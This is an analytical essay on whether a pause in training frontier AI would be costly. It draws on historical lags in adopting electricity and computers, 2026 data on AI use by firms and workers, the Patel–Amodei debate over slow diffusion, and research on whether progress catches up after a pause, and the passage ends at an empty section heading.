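Suppose 100 workers make 100 crates of goods a day. The firm buys a new technology and takes ten workers off production for two years to redesign how everyone works. Output falls to 90 crates, so productivity appears to drop by 10%. The ten workers are developing a better way to run the firm, but the national accounts don't count that as output. When they finish, all 100 workers return to production and make 120 crates a day. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 90 to 120, which overstates the gain. Production is only 20% above its original level, and part of that increase is a return on two years of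 work that the accounts never recorded as an investment.

David described the same gap in the accounts in 2000. Owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, including support, training and time lost to learning. Studies of individual companies had found suspiciously high returns on computers, but most of the excess disappeared when economists allowed for skilled staff, training and reorganization. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson later estimated that counting such investments related to computer hardware and software would put the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official figure.

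Gains also arrive late because each equal step in adoption saves a larger fraction of the inputs still in use. Suppose a new method needs half the inputs of the old one. When its share of production rises from 10% to 20%, the inputs needed per product fall from 0.95 to 0.90, and productivity rises by 5.6%. When the share rises from 60% to 70%, inputs fall from 0.70 to 0.65, and productivity rises by 7.7%. New methods also tend to spread fastest around the middle of their adoption, so David concludes that the largest effect on growth comes only after the halfway mark.

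Both effects would operate during a pause. If firms spent one year redesigning work around existing models and a pause began the next, measured productivity might well rise during the pause. Supporters could not treat that rise as proof that the pause was harmless, because the statistics would not include what newer models might have added.

### Lags across countries and inside one company

Steam, electricity and computers could be unusual cases, so economists have also measured many technologies at once. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. This figure covers only the delay before a technology first arrives in a country, so it leaves out most of the time adoption takes.

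Newer technologies arrived faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the method to 31 technologies and finds an average lag of 41 years. Electricity took 49 years, personal computers 14, the internet 6, and 4G mobile networks 2. Across the sample, the lag is about two-thirds shorter for a technology invented a century later. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, likewise finds that countries have caught up with one another three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on older ones.

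The figure for 4G makes the trend look steeper than it is. It counts people who live within reach of a network, even if they don't use it, and 4G upgraded an existing mobile phone system. Cellphones took 14 years. Solar power took 56 years and electric cars 37, though both are in the later half of the sample. Fink and colleagues also discarded 43% of their estimates as implausible or imprecise. Digital technologies probably now reach most countries within about 15 years, but that doesn't measure how soon a hospital in one of those countries will change how it works.

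A single company can be slow to adopt an available technology even when it has the money and full control. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied how AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, replaced the operators who connected calls by hand. Inventors had built automatic switches by the early 1890s. AT&T began installing them on a large scale only around 1919 and did not retire its last manual exchange until 1978.

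Operators did much more than plug in cables. AT&T had built its billing, telephone numbers, equipment and customers' habits around them, so it had to change all of these together. Automatic switching also paid off first in big cities, where connecting calls by hand had become very complicated, and only later in small towns. But the switches kept changing after the 1890s, and AT&T went through several generations of them over those decades, ending with electronic ones.

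### Do these lags apply to software?

The economist Jack Triplett argued that the comparison with electricity was misleading even for computers, because their prices had fallen so much faster than electricity prices that the pace of electrification was a poor guide to computing. David replied that prices were no reason to dismiss the comparison. The real price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993. Electricity prices fell much more slowly in the 1890s, at a comparably early stage, but nearly as fast in the decade after 1902 and faster after 1912. Triplett thought the 7.9% figure was too low because it ignored how fast bundled software was improving. David thought much of computers' extra speed went into running larger programs full of features that nobody used. Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, who compared the two technologies at length, partly support Triplett,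 finding that prices fell much faster for computing but that electricity spread more widely.

Crafts raises a different objection, that the delay in computing was never very long. Even before 1990, computing and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American growth, more than steam ever added in Britain. Crafts had already described that contribution as relatively large in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001). In Crafts's view, the real puzzle may be why people expected so much of computers so soon. On this view, the productivity lag looks long partly because observers compared computers with their hopes rather than with steam.

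The strongest reason to expect AI to spread faster is that it needs fewer new buildings. A manufacturer who wanted a motor on every machine in 1905 had to buy the motors and often build a new factory, whereas a law firm can use a new AI model through the computers it already owns.

But much of the old delay came from procedures rather than buildings. AT&T's billing system and the office routines that David describes are examples, and software has plenty of similar obstacles. I therefore expect AI's adoption lag to be well below forty years and its productivity lag to shrink by less. Faster adoption also makes it harder to pause for long without losing much benefit. If firms can work through a backlog in eight years instead of forty, they will run out of new uses for a frozen model much sooner.

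### A moving frontier

In all of these cases, the technology that people finally adopted was much better and cheaper than the version they had been slow to adopt, which makes the lags hard to apply to a pause.

| Technology | Growth in use | Fall in cost over a similar period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | 160,000 horsepower in 1830, about 2 million in 1870 | A year of one horsepower cost £20.40 in 1830 and £8 in 1870 |
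| Electric drive in American factories | 11% of factory drive in 1904, 53% in 1919 | The real price of electricity fell by almost 80% between 1902 and 1920 |
| Computers in American business | 4.9% of equipment services in 1985, 18.4% in 1992 | The real price of computer services fell by almost 40% between 1987 and 1993 |

The real price of electricity fell faster as its use spread. By David's figures, it fell by 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, by 6.8% a year over the next decade, and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. The total fall was about four-fifths, most of it after 1902, when factories had only begun to switch to electricity. Steam engines also became more efficient, so that an engine of the early twentieth century needed only 2 pounds of coal to do work that took a Watt engine 12.5 pounds.

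This changes what a forty-year lag means. Suppose there are 100 factories and electricity costs 100 in 1892. At that price, ten factories would gain by switching to it, and each one-point fall in price adds one more. By 1902 the price is 88, so 22 would gain. By 1920 it is 19, and 91 would gain.

If the price of electricity had stayed at its 1902 level of 88, only 22 factories would ever have switched. If ten had already done so, the real backlog in 1902 was twelve. Someone looking back from 1920 would see that almost every factory was going to switch and could mistake the other 69 for part of that backlog, but what held those factories back was the price of electricity rather than poor management.

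The historical lags mostly measure how long people took to exploit what a technology eventually became, so they overstate the deployment overhang at any one time. They are evidence that adoption is slow, but not that a frozen technology would keep yielding gains for forty years, or even ten.

### Freezing electricity in 1890

If electrical technology had stopped improving in 1890, manufacturers would have had reliable direct-current motors, mostly small ones, and power stations that served only their own neighborhoods. They would have lacked the alternating-current motor, which Nikola Tesla had invented in 1888 but Westinghouse did not sell until 1892. It was smaller, lighter, simpler and cheaper than a direct-current motor, and it didn't throw off sparks, which were a serious hazard in a textile mill full of lint. Alternating current also let utilities send power over long distances. The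 hydroelectric station at Niagara Falls and the large steam turbines that made city power cheap came later still.

In 1890, manufacturers had a backlog of uses for existing electric motors that could have taken years to work through. General Electric's 43 motors in Schenectady ran on direct current, as did nearly all industrial motors until after 1900. If no better motors had been coming, more manufacturers might have divided their machines into groups, shut down idle departments and built safer workshops.

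But factories could not have made the gains of the 1920s that way. Putting a motor on every machine required five to seven times as much motor capacity as using one motor for the group, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Many factories could not have afforded that without cheap motors and cheap power. Large factories in 1891 were still better off with steam. I think a freeze in 1890 would have prevented most of the later surge, although nobody can calculate how much.

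The loss from a freeze depends heavily on its date. According to David, engineers had the main components of a universal supply system by about 1903, and by 1920 they also had cheap power and machines that suited it. A freeze in 1920 would probably have preserved most of the next decade's gains, because manufacturers achieved them largely by building new factories around equipment they could already buy.

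Mollick's forecast of a decade of disruption from existing models assumes that AI is closer to where electricity was in 1920 than in 1890. He may be right, but that depends less on the technology's age than on whether firms that use little AI are held back by their own organization or by models that still make too many mistakes for the job. During a training pause, firms could reorganize and developers could redesign products around existing models, much as toolmakers redesigned lathes around the motor, but models that weren't good enough would not improve.

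### Freezing computing in 1975

By 1975, businesses had mainframes, minicomputers and early microprocessors, but could have done much more with them. Banks could have computerized more of their accounts, and manufacturers more of their stock control. In 1979, computers still provided barely half a percent of the services that businesses got from their equipment.

But the later acceleration depended on better machines. According to David, the cost of a given amount of computer performance was falling by about 20% a year in the 1990s. At that rate, the same money would have bought almost 90 times as much computing in 1995 as in 1975. A freeze in 1975 would have left businesses paying 1975 prices for 1975 performance, with no affordable personal computer for each employee and very little of what became the internet.

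Growth accounting gives a rough idea of how much growth a freeze on computing technology would have removed. Of the 2.43% annual growth in American output per hour between 1996 and 2001, 0.77 points came from rising productivity in the industries that made computers, software and communications equipment. Those gains came mostly from improvements in the technology itself, so a freeze would have removed nearly all of them. Another 1.02 points came from businesses acquiring more of this equipment. Perhaps some of that growth would have survived a freeze, but businesses acquired the equipment largely because it kept getting better and cheaper.

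David's history also contains an argument for a freeze. In the 1970s, several companies sold machines designed for one job, such as word processing for contracts and insurance forms. Personal computers displaced these machines during the 1980s because they were more flexible and easier to upgrade. Offices then had to adapt a general-purpose machine to each task, and adapt again whenever the software changed. David thinks constant innovation made it harder for organizations to settle into efficient routines, and that "futzing around" with new systems held back their productivity.

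If computing had been frozen in 1975, manufacturers might have perfected those specialized machines, and offices might have learned to use them very well. Some users could even have been better off for the first few years than they actually were. David says that no one has the figures to judge whether the actual path was a mistake. Still, such gains come from learning to use a fixed technology, so they shrink as people finish learning, while the loss from not having better computers would have grown every year.

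## How large the AI backlog is in 2026, and what causes it

Whether AI today is closer to electricity in 1890 or in 1920 depends on how much existing models could do that people don't yet use them for, and why. Nobody measures this unused capability directly. Surveys count the firms and workers that use AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to compare that use with what the models could do.

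### Counting firms

In the largest survey of firms, the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Health care and social assistance was slightly above the average, but nursing homes and other residential facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

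The share of firms that report using AI depends a good deal on how the Census Bureau words the question. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. When it asked about any business function instead, the figure rose to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In October 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). That change seems to have confused few people, since the figure only slipped from 24.6% to 24.2% before rising again.

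Other estimates of the share of firms using AI are much higher. Ramp sells payment cards and expense software, so it can see what its customers buy. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses Ramp's data and reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, puts the figure at 55.9% and stresses that it describes Ramp's own sample. Payments are harder to exaggerate than survey answers, but Ramp's customers may not be typical of American firms, and the figure misses firms that use only free chatbots. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI.

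*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Allen (2026), explains why three good surveys gave such different rates of AI adoption at the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. The other two surveys found that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs and that 78% worked for an employer that used AI of any kind. The share of firms can differ widely from the share of workers because more than half of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ 56% of workers.

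Suppose a town has nine shops with five workers each and a factory with 455, and only the factory uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of workers work for a firm that does. If 40% of the factory's workers use AI themselves, then 36% of the town's workers use it.

These figures don't measure how much a firm does with AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds use it only to help people with their tasks. In North Carolina, where adoption is close to the national pattern, most firms that use AI have made no operational changes to support it, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

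The effects are correspondingly small. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten say it has had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The productivity J-curve could hide some early gains, but not many if most firms haven't started to redesign their work.

### Counting workers

The best figures on how much people use AI come from the Real-Time Population Survey of American adults aged 18 to 64. In May 2026, 45.2% of employed respondents used generative AI for their jobs, up from 40.7% six months earlier (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*). But AI use accounted for only 6.3% of all work hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of all work hours.

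If AI users work about as many hours as other workers, they save about 4.9% of their work time (2.2 divided by 0.452). If every worker used AI the way current users do, this wider use alone would raise the total saving from 2.2% to roughly 4.9% of work hours. That estimate is probably too high, because people whose jobs suit AI tend to adopt it first.

So if the backlog is large, most of it must come from deeper use. Franke, the Dutch doctor, estimates that she saves a third of her time, about seven times what the average user saves.

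Other surveys differ on how many people use AI, but they show that most use it lightly. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports Census Bureau data from August 2026 in which about 55% of workers use AI on the job, most often to look things up. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a two-year study by Gallup and two other organizations in which 28% of employees use it at least weekly. People also use AI mainly as a search engine outside work. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) describes a Census Bureau survey from June 2025 in which only 4.5% of respondents had used AI instead of hiring someone.

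### Comparing use with ability

OpenAI's January 2026 comparison of heavy and typical users is based on reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working out an answer. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many as the median user. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as many. OpenAI reports that 19% of active users on its business plan have never tried data analysis and 14% have never used a reasoning model.

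The sevenfold figure is weak evidence of the backlog's size. Heavy users of most products use them several times as much as typical users do, and many people at the median may have easy questions. If OpenAI released a much stronger model and everybody doubled their use, the ratio would also still be seven, even if the gap between what the model can do and what people use it for had grown. OpenAI calls its estimate conservative because it leaves out customers with the most expensive plans, but including them would only show that some people use AI even more.

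Business users who have never tried data analysis already have access to it, so they don't need a better model to start. But 81% have tried it, which suggests that most light users aren't held back by never having tried the feature.

Anthropic has made a more direct comparison using its Economic Index, a series of reports that classify what people ask Claude to do. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory took earlier ratings of which work tasks a language model could in theory make at least twice as fast, and checked which of those tasks people use Claude for at work. In computing and mathematical jobs, the ratings cover 94% of tasks and actual use covers 33%.

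The 33% understates overall AI use because it leaves out work that people do with ChatGPT or Gemini. The 94% is more doubtful. It comes from human and model ratings of task descriptions, and a task that looks easy in a description may be hard to do reliably in a real office.

| Measure | Publisher | Latest figure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | US Census Bureau | 25.0% (November 2026) | How much they use it, and how many people they employ |
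| Businesses that paid for AI that month | Ramp | 55.9% (September 2026) | Free tools, and firms outside Ramp's sample |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | Real-Time Population Survey | 45.2% (May 2026) | How often they use it |
| Work hours that involve generative AI | Real-Time Population Survey | 6.3% (May 2026) | Whether the AI helped |
| Work hours that generative AI saves | Real-Time Population Survey | 2.2% (May 2026) | Mistakes in workers' own estimates |
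| Reasoning that heavy users request, relative to typical users | OpenAI | 7 times (January 2026) | What the models could do for either group |
| Tasks in computing and mathematical jobs that people use Claude for | Anthropic | 33%, against 94% in theory (March 2026) | Other companies' models, and whether the theory is right |

### Faster than the PC, at least at home

By late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) finds that AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did in their first years.

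AI's lead over the PC is much smaller at work. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 28% of workers used AI on the job after two years, compared with 25% who used a PC three years after IBM launched its first. Much of AI's overall lead comes from use at home, where a chatbot is free to try but an early PC was a major purchase.

Deep use has grown more slowly. In November 2025, only 12% of workers had used generative AI every day of the previous week, up about three percentage points in a year, according to Allen. The time workers save rose from 1.4% of all hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in May 2026. Over roughly the same period, the length of software tasks that Anthropic's best models could complete grew from minutes to hours, so the models' capabilities grew far more than the benefits people got from them.

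That is still quick by historical standards. Electricity supplied less than 5% of American factory power 18 years after Edison's company broke ground on its first power station, whereas workers were already using AI in 6.3% of work hours three and a half years after ChatGPT. The comparison favors AI, though, because an electric motor that supplied a factory's power was doing the work, while a worker using a chatbot may be getting very little from it.

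If the Census Bureau's figure keeps rising by about eight points a year, half of American firms will use AI by around the end of 2029. Firms have been good at predicting their own adoption over short periods. In surveys from December to early May, 20–23% expected to be using AI within six months (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), and 21–25% were using it between June and early November.

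Executives in seven countries expect much slower growth in first use of AI over the next three years. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that a net 4% of firms expect to start using AI in that period. If they are right, most further growth in AI use will have to come from firms that already use it.

### Patel's argument that slow adoption is an excuse

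Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks most of the gap isn't a backlog. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope for missing capabilities", an excuse people make when models can't do the work.

Patel begins by arguing that companies hire people all the time, even though they struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. He quotes Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy immediately. An AI with the abilities of a human worker should be even easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with every other copy. A company that had checked one copy could add a thousand more without worrying that they would turn out worse.

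Patel reasons that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on an AI as capable as knowledge workers. But they spend roughly a ten-thousandth of what those workers earn, so he concludes that the models are nowhere near as capable.

Patel thinks the main thing AI models lack is the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said she had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses that people are valuable because they can learn such a task from a little feedback. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and he thinks it isn't worth building a training program for every small task.

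Patel also sees evidence in how AI companies spend their money. They pay for elaborate exercises that teach models to use Excel or a web browser, which would be pointless if the models were about to learn such things by themselves. He expects AI to need another five to ten years to match people at learning on the job.

### Amodei's reply

Patel put the argument to Amodei in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that slow diffusion is real and that the models' limits are only part of the cause. He expects AI to spread much faster than any previous technology, but "not infinitely fast".

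His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company does, although it is very easy to set up and developers at both have equal reason to use it. The food company's lawyers, security staff and compliance staff have to approve it. Its leaders, who may know little about AI, have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, then explain the decision to managers two levels down and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers.

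After the purchase, somebody still has to change the security permissions and rewrite the old software that checks code before release. Amodei said that the model can do the rewriting but that somebody has to ask it to.

Amodei pointed to Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year to an annual rate of around $10 billion. The company was doing everything it could to grow 20- or 30-fold instead, but customers still took time to adopt its products. He expects a delay even after AI matches the best human experts at intellectual work. Trillions of dollars in revenue might then take another year or two to arrive, or conceivably five.

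He also doubted that learning on the job matters as much as Patel thinks. A coding agent can read a company's entire codebase and pick up at once what a new engineer might take six months to learn. Patel answered that programming is unusual because so much of what a programmer needs to know is already in the code. This is a good answer, since a nurse, for example, may know which patients' families want a phone call without ever having written it down. Amodei thinks developers have a good chance of solving this kind of learning within a year or two, but that is a forecast about better models, so it doesn't add to the present backlog.

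### Two different gaps

Amodei and Patel disagree less than the word "cope" suggests. Amodei said that today's AI is not a general replacement for human workers, and that models couldn't yet operate a computer reliably enough, which was blocking deployment. Patel accepted that organizational delays might slow adoption slightly.

Patel and Amodei are mostly explaining different things. Patel explains why companies haven't replaced their office staff with AI, while Amodei explains why a food company that would benefit from a coding agent doesn't have one yet. Both explanations can be true, but only the food company's case is a backlog. Both men also have reasons to favor their own explanations. Amodei sells the product that he says customers are slow to install. Patel relies partly on his own attempts to use AI for tasks such as finding the best clips in a transcript, where he rates the models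 seven out of ten.

Patel's argument from spending is weaker than he thinks, because a large gap at one moment doesn't show whether adoption is slow or has only just begun. In the interview, he put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year, about 5,000 times Anthropic's revenue at the time. At tenfold growth a year, Anthropic would close a gap that size in under four years, though Amodei doesn't expect growth to stay that fast.

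The comparison with hiring also has a weakness, because companies already have contracts, references, managers and laws for dealing with human employees and have little of this for AI. Patel is probably right that a true digital worker would spread quickly anyway. But today's weaker models may still have unused value, because a tool that can't adapt to a workplace may be useful only after people adapt the workplace to it.

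Missing abilities can therefore slow adoption. If a model can't pick up a laboratory's habits, somebody has to spend time writing them down. A better model might make this unnecessary. During a pause, organizations could still close this part of the gap, but only if they were willing to do the extra work.

### Evidence from real work

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, which removed most of the organizational obstacles. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. Legal review and staff training were not obstacles here, so the results are evidence that the models lacked the necessary ability.

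Epoch AI graded the results by hand. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how much useful work a model can do. OpenAI's report contrasts its light users with a test in which models completed about 70% of tasks at an expert's level. A backlog measured that way will include some abilities the models don't have.

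But a model that does worse than an employee can still be useful. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, and a draft that is 82% of the way there may save its reader hours. Original research is also harder than most office work, so an insurance office might get better results from these models.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) provides the best evidence of slow reorganization. It tracked 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. An order from management can't make a model more capable, so the developers had probably been leaving much of its ability unused.

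The study covered only one firm, in the field where AI is strongest. Developers told to double their number of code changes can also do so by splitting each large change into two small ones. As the study's title suggests, once AI speeds up writing code, the people who check it become the next constraint.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar constraint on a larger scale. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The models could write the code and developers were using them, so these results point to other bottlenecks.

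A large increase in coding speed can lead to a much smaller increase in releases, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 are coding. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, it takes 13 hours, but reviewing, testing and deciding what to build still take 64. The release now takes 77 hours, so the team can produce 30% more releases in the same time. Even if coding took no time, the team could produce only 56% more.

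A stronger coding model would therefore add little at this team unless it could also do some of the work that takes up the other 64 hours. The team could reduce those hours during a pause by reorganizing how it reviews and tests code. But neither reorganization nor a better model would create more customers for its software. Some AI ability may remain unused because there is no demand for more of what it produces.

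Firms that don't use AI give reasons that are harder to classify. In *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, Smith reports that among firms with no plans to use AI in the following six months, about 63% say it doesn't apply to their business, 22% say they don't know enough about it, 22% have privacy or security concerns, and only 7% mention cost. Lack of knowledge and privacy concerns are mostly adoption problems. "Doesn't apply" could reflect either an adoption problem or a limit on what AI can do. For example, a roofer may be right that a chatbot can't lay tiles but may never have considered using one to write invoices.

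### How much would be left during a pause

Only the part of the gap caused by slow adoption is a true backlog. Nobody has measured its size, but the evidence gives a rough idea.

If more people used AI as intensively as current users do, that would add at most about 2.7% of work hours, the difference between 4.9% and 2.2%. Nearly all of this gain would remain available during a training pause, because it requires only that more people do what others already do.

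Deeper use of AI is worth more, but only some of that value would be available during a pause. Software is the best guide, since AI is good at it and firms have pushed its use hard. Existing models have raised software releases by 30%. If they could eventually raise output by as much in 40% of all work, and by about 5% in the rest, total output would be about 15% higher than without AI, equal to roughly seven years of growth at 2% a year. The 40% is a guess, and much other work may suit today's models less well than programming does. But software firms have not finished reorganizing, so 30% may be too low for them.

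This estimate is several times what people get from AI now, which supports Mollick's view that existing models could keep changing work for years. It is also far below what the 94% figure seems to imply. Most of the apparent gap between what models can do and what people use them for probably comes from abilities the models still lack, and a pause would leave people without those abilities.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by only 1.4% over the next three years, and they presumably expect the models to improve in that time. At that rate, a 15% gain would take about three decades. The executives may be too cautious, as people who have seen a new technology disappoint often are, but their forecast suggests that firms would still be far from clearing the backlog after a pause of two or three years.

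Developers could also work around some missing abilities without training a stronger model. For example, a company could build the biologist a tool that stores every slide she has corrected and shows the model the most similar ones before it judges a new dot. The model would not learn as a new assistant would, but it might make fewer mistakes. It is uncertain how much such tools can help, and a pause would give developers a strong reason to find out.

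## Whether progress catches up after a pause

At the end of a two-year pause, firms would still have plenty of work left to do deploying existing models. How quickly stronger models would then arrive depends on the catch-up share, the fraction of the missed progress that developers soon recover.

In *Cruxes for overhang*, from the research group AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman graphs possible paths for either AI capabilities or the size of the largest training run over time. Without a pause, the line climbs steadily. During a pause, it stays flat. After the pause, at one extreme, it shoots up until it meets the no-pause line and then follows it, a catch-up share of 1. At the other extreme, it climbs at its old slope and stays behind by the full length of the pause, a catch-up share of 0. Stein-Perlman expects the result to fall somewhere between these extremes but doesn't know where.

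Suppose a two-year pause begins in January 2027. If developers recover none of the lost progress (a share of 0), in January 2030 they will have the models they would otherwise have had in January 2028. If they have fully caught up by then, they will have made three years of progress in the year after the pause.

The share also matters to a company that is thinking of pausing alone. The company can regain most of its lead afterwards if the share is high, but loses the lead permanently if the share is low.

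### What raises the share and what lowers it

Stein-Perlman asks how much worse than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with as much computing power as was used to train GPT-4. If it would have been nearly as good, progress depends mainly on chips, and a developer who suddenly gets more of them can jump ahead. If it would have been far worse, developers needed the research done in the intervening years, and chips alone could not have replaced it.

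Cheaper chips and published methods raise the share of lost progress that is recovered after a pause, as long as both keep coming during it. A pause that stopped only the largest training runs would let most of this work continue. Researchers could keep testing ideas in small experiments, and smaller companies could learn what the leaders already knew, so more of them would be ready to compete when the pause ended.

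Companies recover less of the progress lost to a pause because people learn some skills only by building large models. A company will do better with a huge training run if it did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Stein-Perlman adds that new models normally bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, produce useful data and speed up the work on their successors, and that a pause interrupts all of this. A company that canceled its data centers during the pause would also have to build them before it could catch up, which takes time.

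A large deployment backlog probably raises the share of delayed progress that developers recover after a pause, because customers who keep finding new uses for old models also keep funding chips and staff. If customers had already run out of new uses, a pause would leave the industry short of money and slow to restart.

A slowdown in chip supply differs from a training pause because it leaves developers no idle chips to catch up with later. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models AI progress as proportional to growth in computing power, so halving one growth rate halves the other. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, the paper estimates that a slowdown would delay AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. The estimate assumes that software can't drive an intelligence explosion by itself, which is contestable.

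### Why a sudden end matters

A high catch-up share is dangerous only if developers can use what they have stored all at once, so Stein-Perlman considers separately how a pause ends. A limit on training might expire on schedule, or a court might strike it down. A government might repeal it in a panic because a rival had pulled ahead, or companies might find a way around it.

Suppose the computing power available for training quadruples every year, and a two-year ban on larger training runs ends overnight. Developers can then do a run 16 times as large as any before it. If the government instead lets the limit double every three months, the limit takes another two years to catch up with the available computing power, and each new run can be at most twice as large as the previous limit allowed. Developers catch up completely in both cases, but in the second they can study several models along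 the way.

Those intermediate models are valuable to safety researchers. Stein-Perlman argues that time is worth most to them when AI is close to being very dangerous, since they then have the best models to examine and the clearest idea of the dangers. A rebound could shorten that period. He advises planning what comes after a limit before imposing it, such as a limit that rises gradually or a rule that developers must pass safety tests.

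### The search for a precedent

Jeffrey Heninger, also of AI Impacts, searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for technologies that had jumped forward after a pause, including those from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies of sudden advances. He found almost no examples in which something outside the technology interrupted a steady trend and a burst of growth then returned progress to that trend.

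The land speed record came closest to catching up after a pause. It stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War and, apart from a new record in 1947, made little progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after the first Boeing 707s entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but they didn't quite return to the old trend before progress stopped again.

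Fiber-optic cables appear to fit the pattern better, because their capacity stalled and then returned fully to trend. But that pause happened because the next generation of cables needed three technical changes at once, where earlier ones had mostly needed one, and not because anyone imposed it. The United States did impose a pause on alcohol, which it banned from 1920 to 1933. Industry in general became more efficient during those years, yet Americans drank less after the ban than before it. This is some evidence against a sudden fall in the cost of making alcohol, though Heninger could not find data on the costs.

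He offers three reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for instance, American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them a year later under strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may not come back. And if the banned technology was the main use for some input, people stop improving the input too.

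Some of Heninger's readers thought he had dismissed his own evidence. Progress on the land speed record stopped for an outside reason, its main input improved, and progress then sped up. Heninger replied that few people spend much money on record-breaking cars. If the record had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car years earlier, and there would have been no jump.

Readers also proposed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as an example. The great powers agreed at Washington in 1922 to limit their battleships, and the treaty lapsed in 1936. The US Navy had seven large aircraft carriers when it entered World War II and built 27 more during the war. Countries had built few warships under the treaty, but aircraft had improved so much that the new carriers were far more useful than they would have been in 1922. Heninger checked the tonnage of the great powers' fleets and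 found an apparent jump for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the others. A naval writer then persuaded him that the figures were too unreliable to use, because some were wrong by a factor of ten. The writer also argued that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, with or without the treaty.

The naval case is poor evidence about technical progress because its data are mostly ship counts, but it is better evidence about how restraint ends. Countries may drop an AI agreement for the same reason they dropped naval limits, and they would then spend as much as they could.

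Heninger's search should make people less confident that a jump is the normal result of a pause, but it can't rule one out for AI, because very few technologies have been stopped from outside and then fully released. His third reason is also weaker for AI than it looks. Cars could use jet engines in 1963 because airlines and air forces had been paying for better ones. During a training pause, customers who run existing models would keep paying for better chips. If the pause also stopped the use of AI, demand for chips would collapse and Heninger's reasoning would apply much better.

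### Repeating the old path with an eighth of the chips

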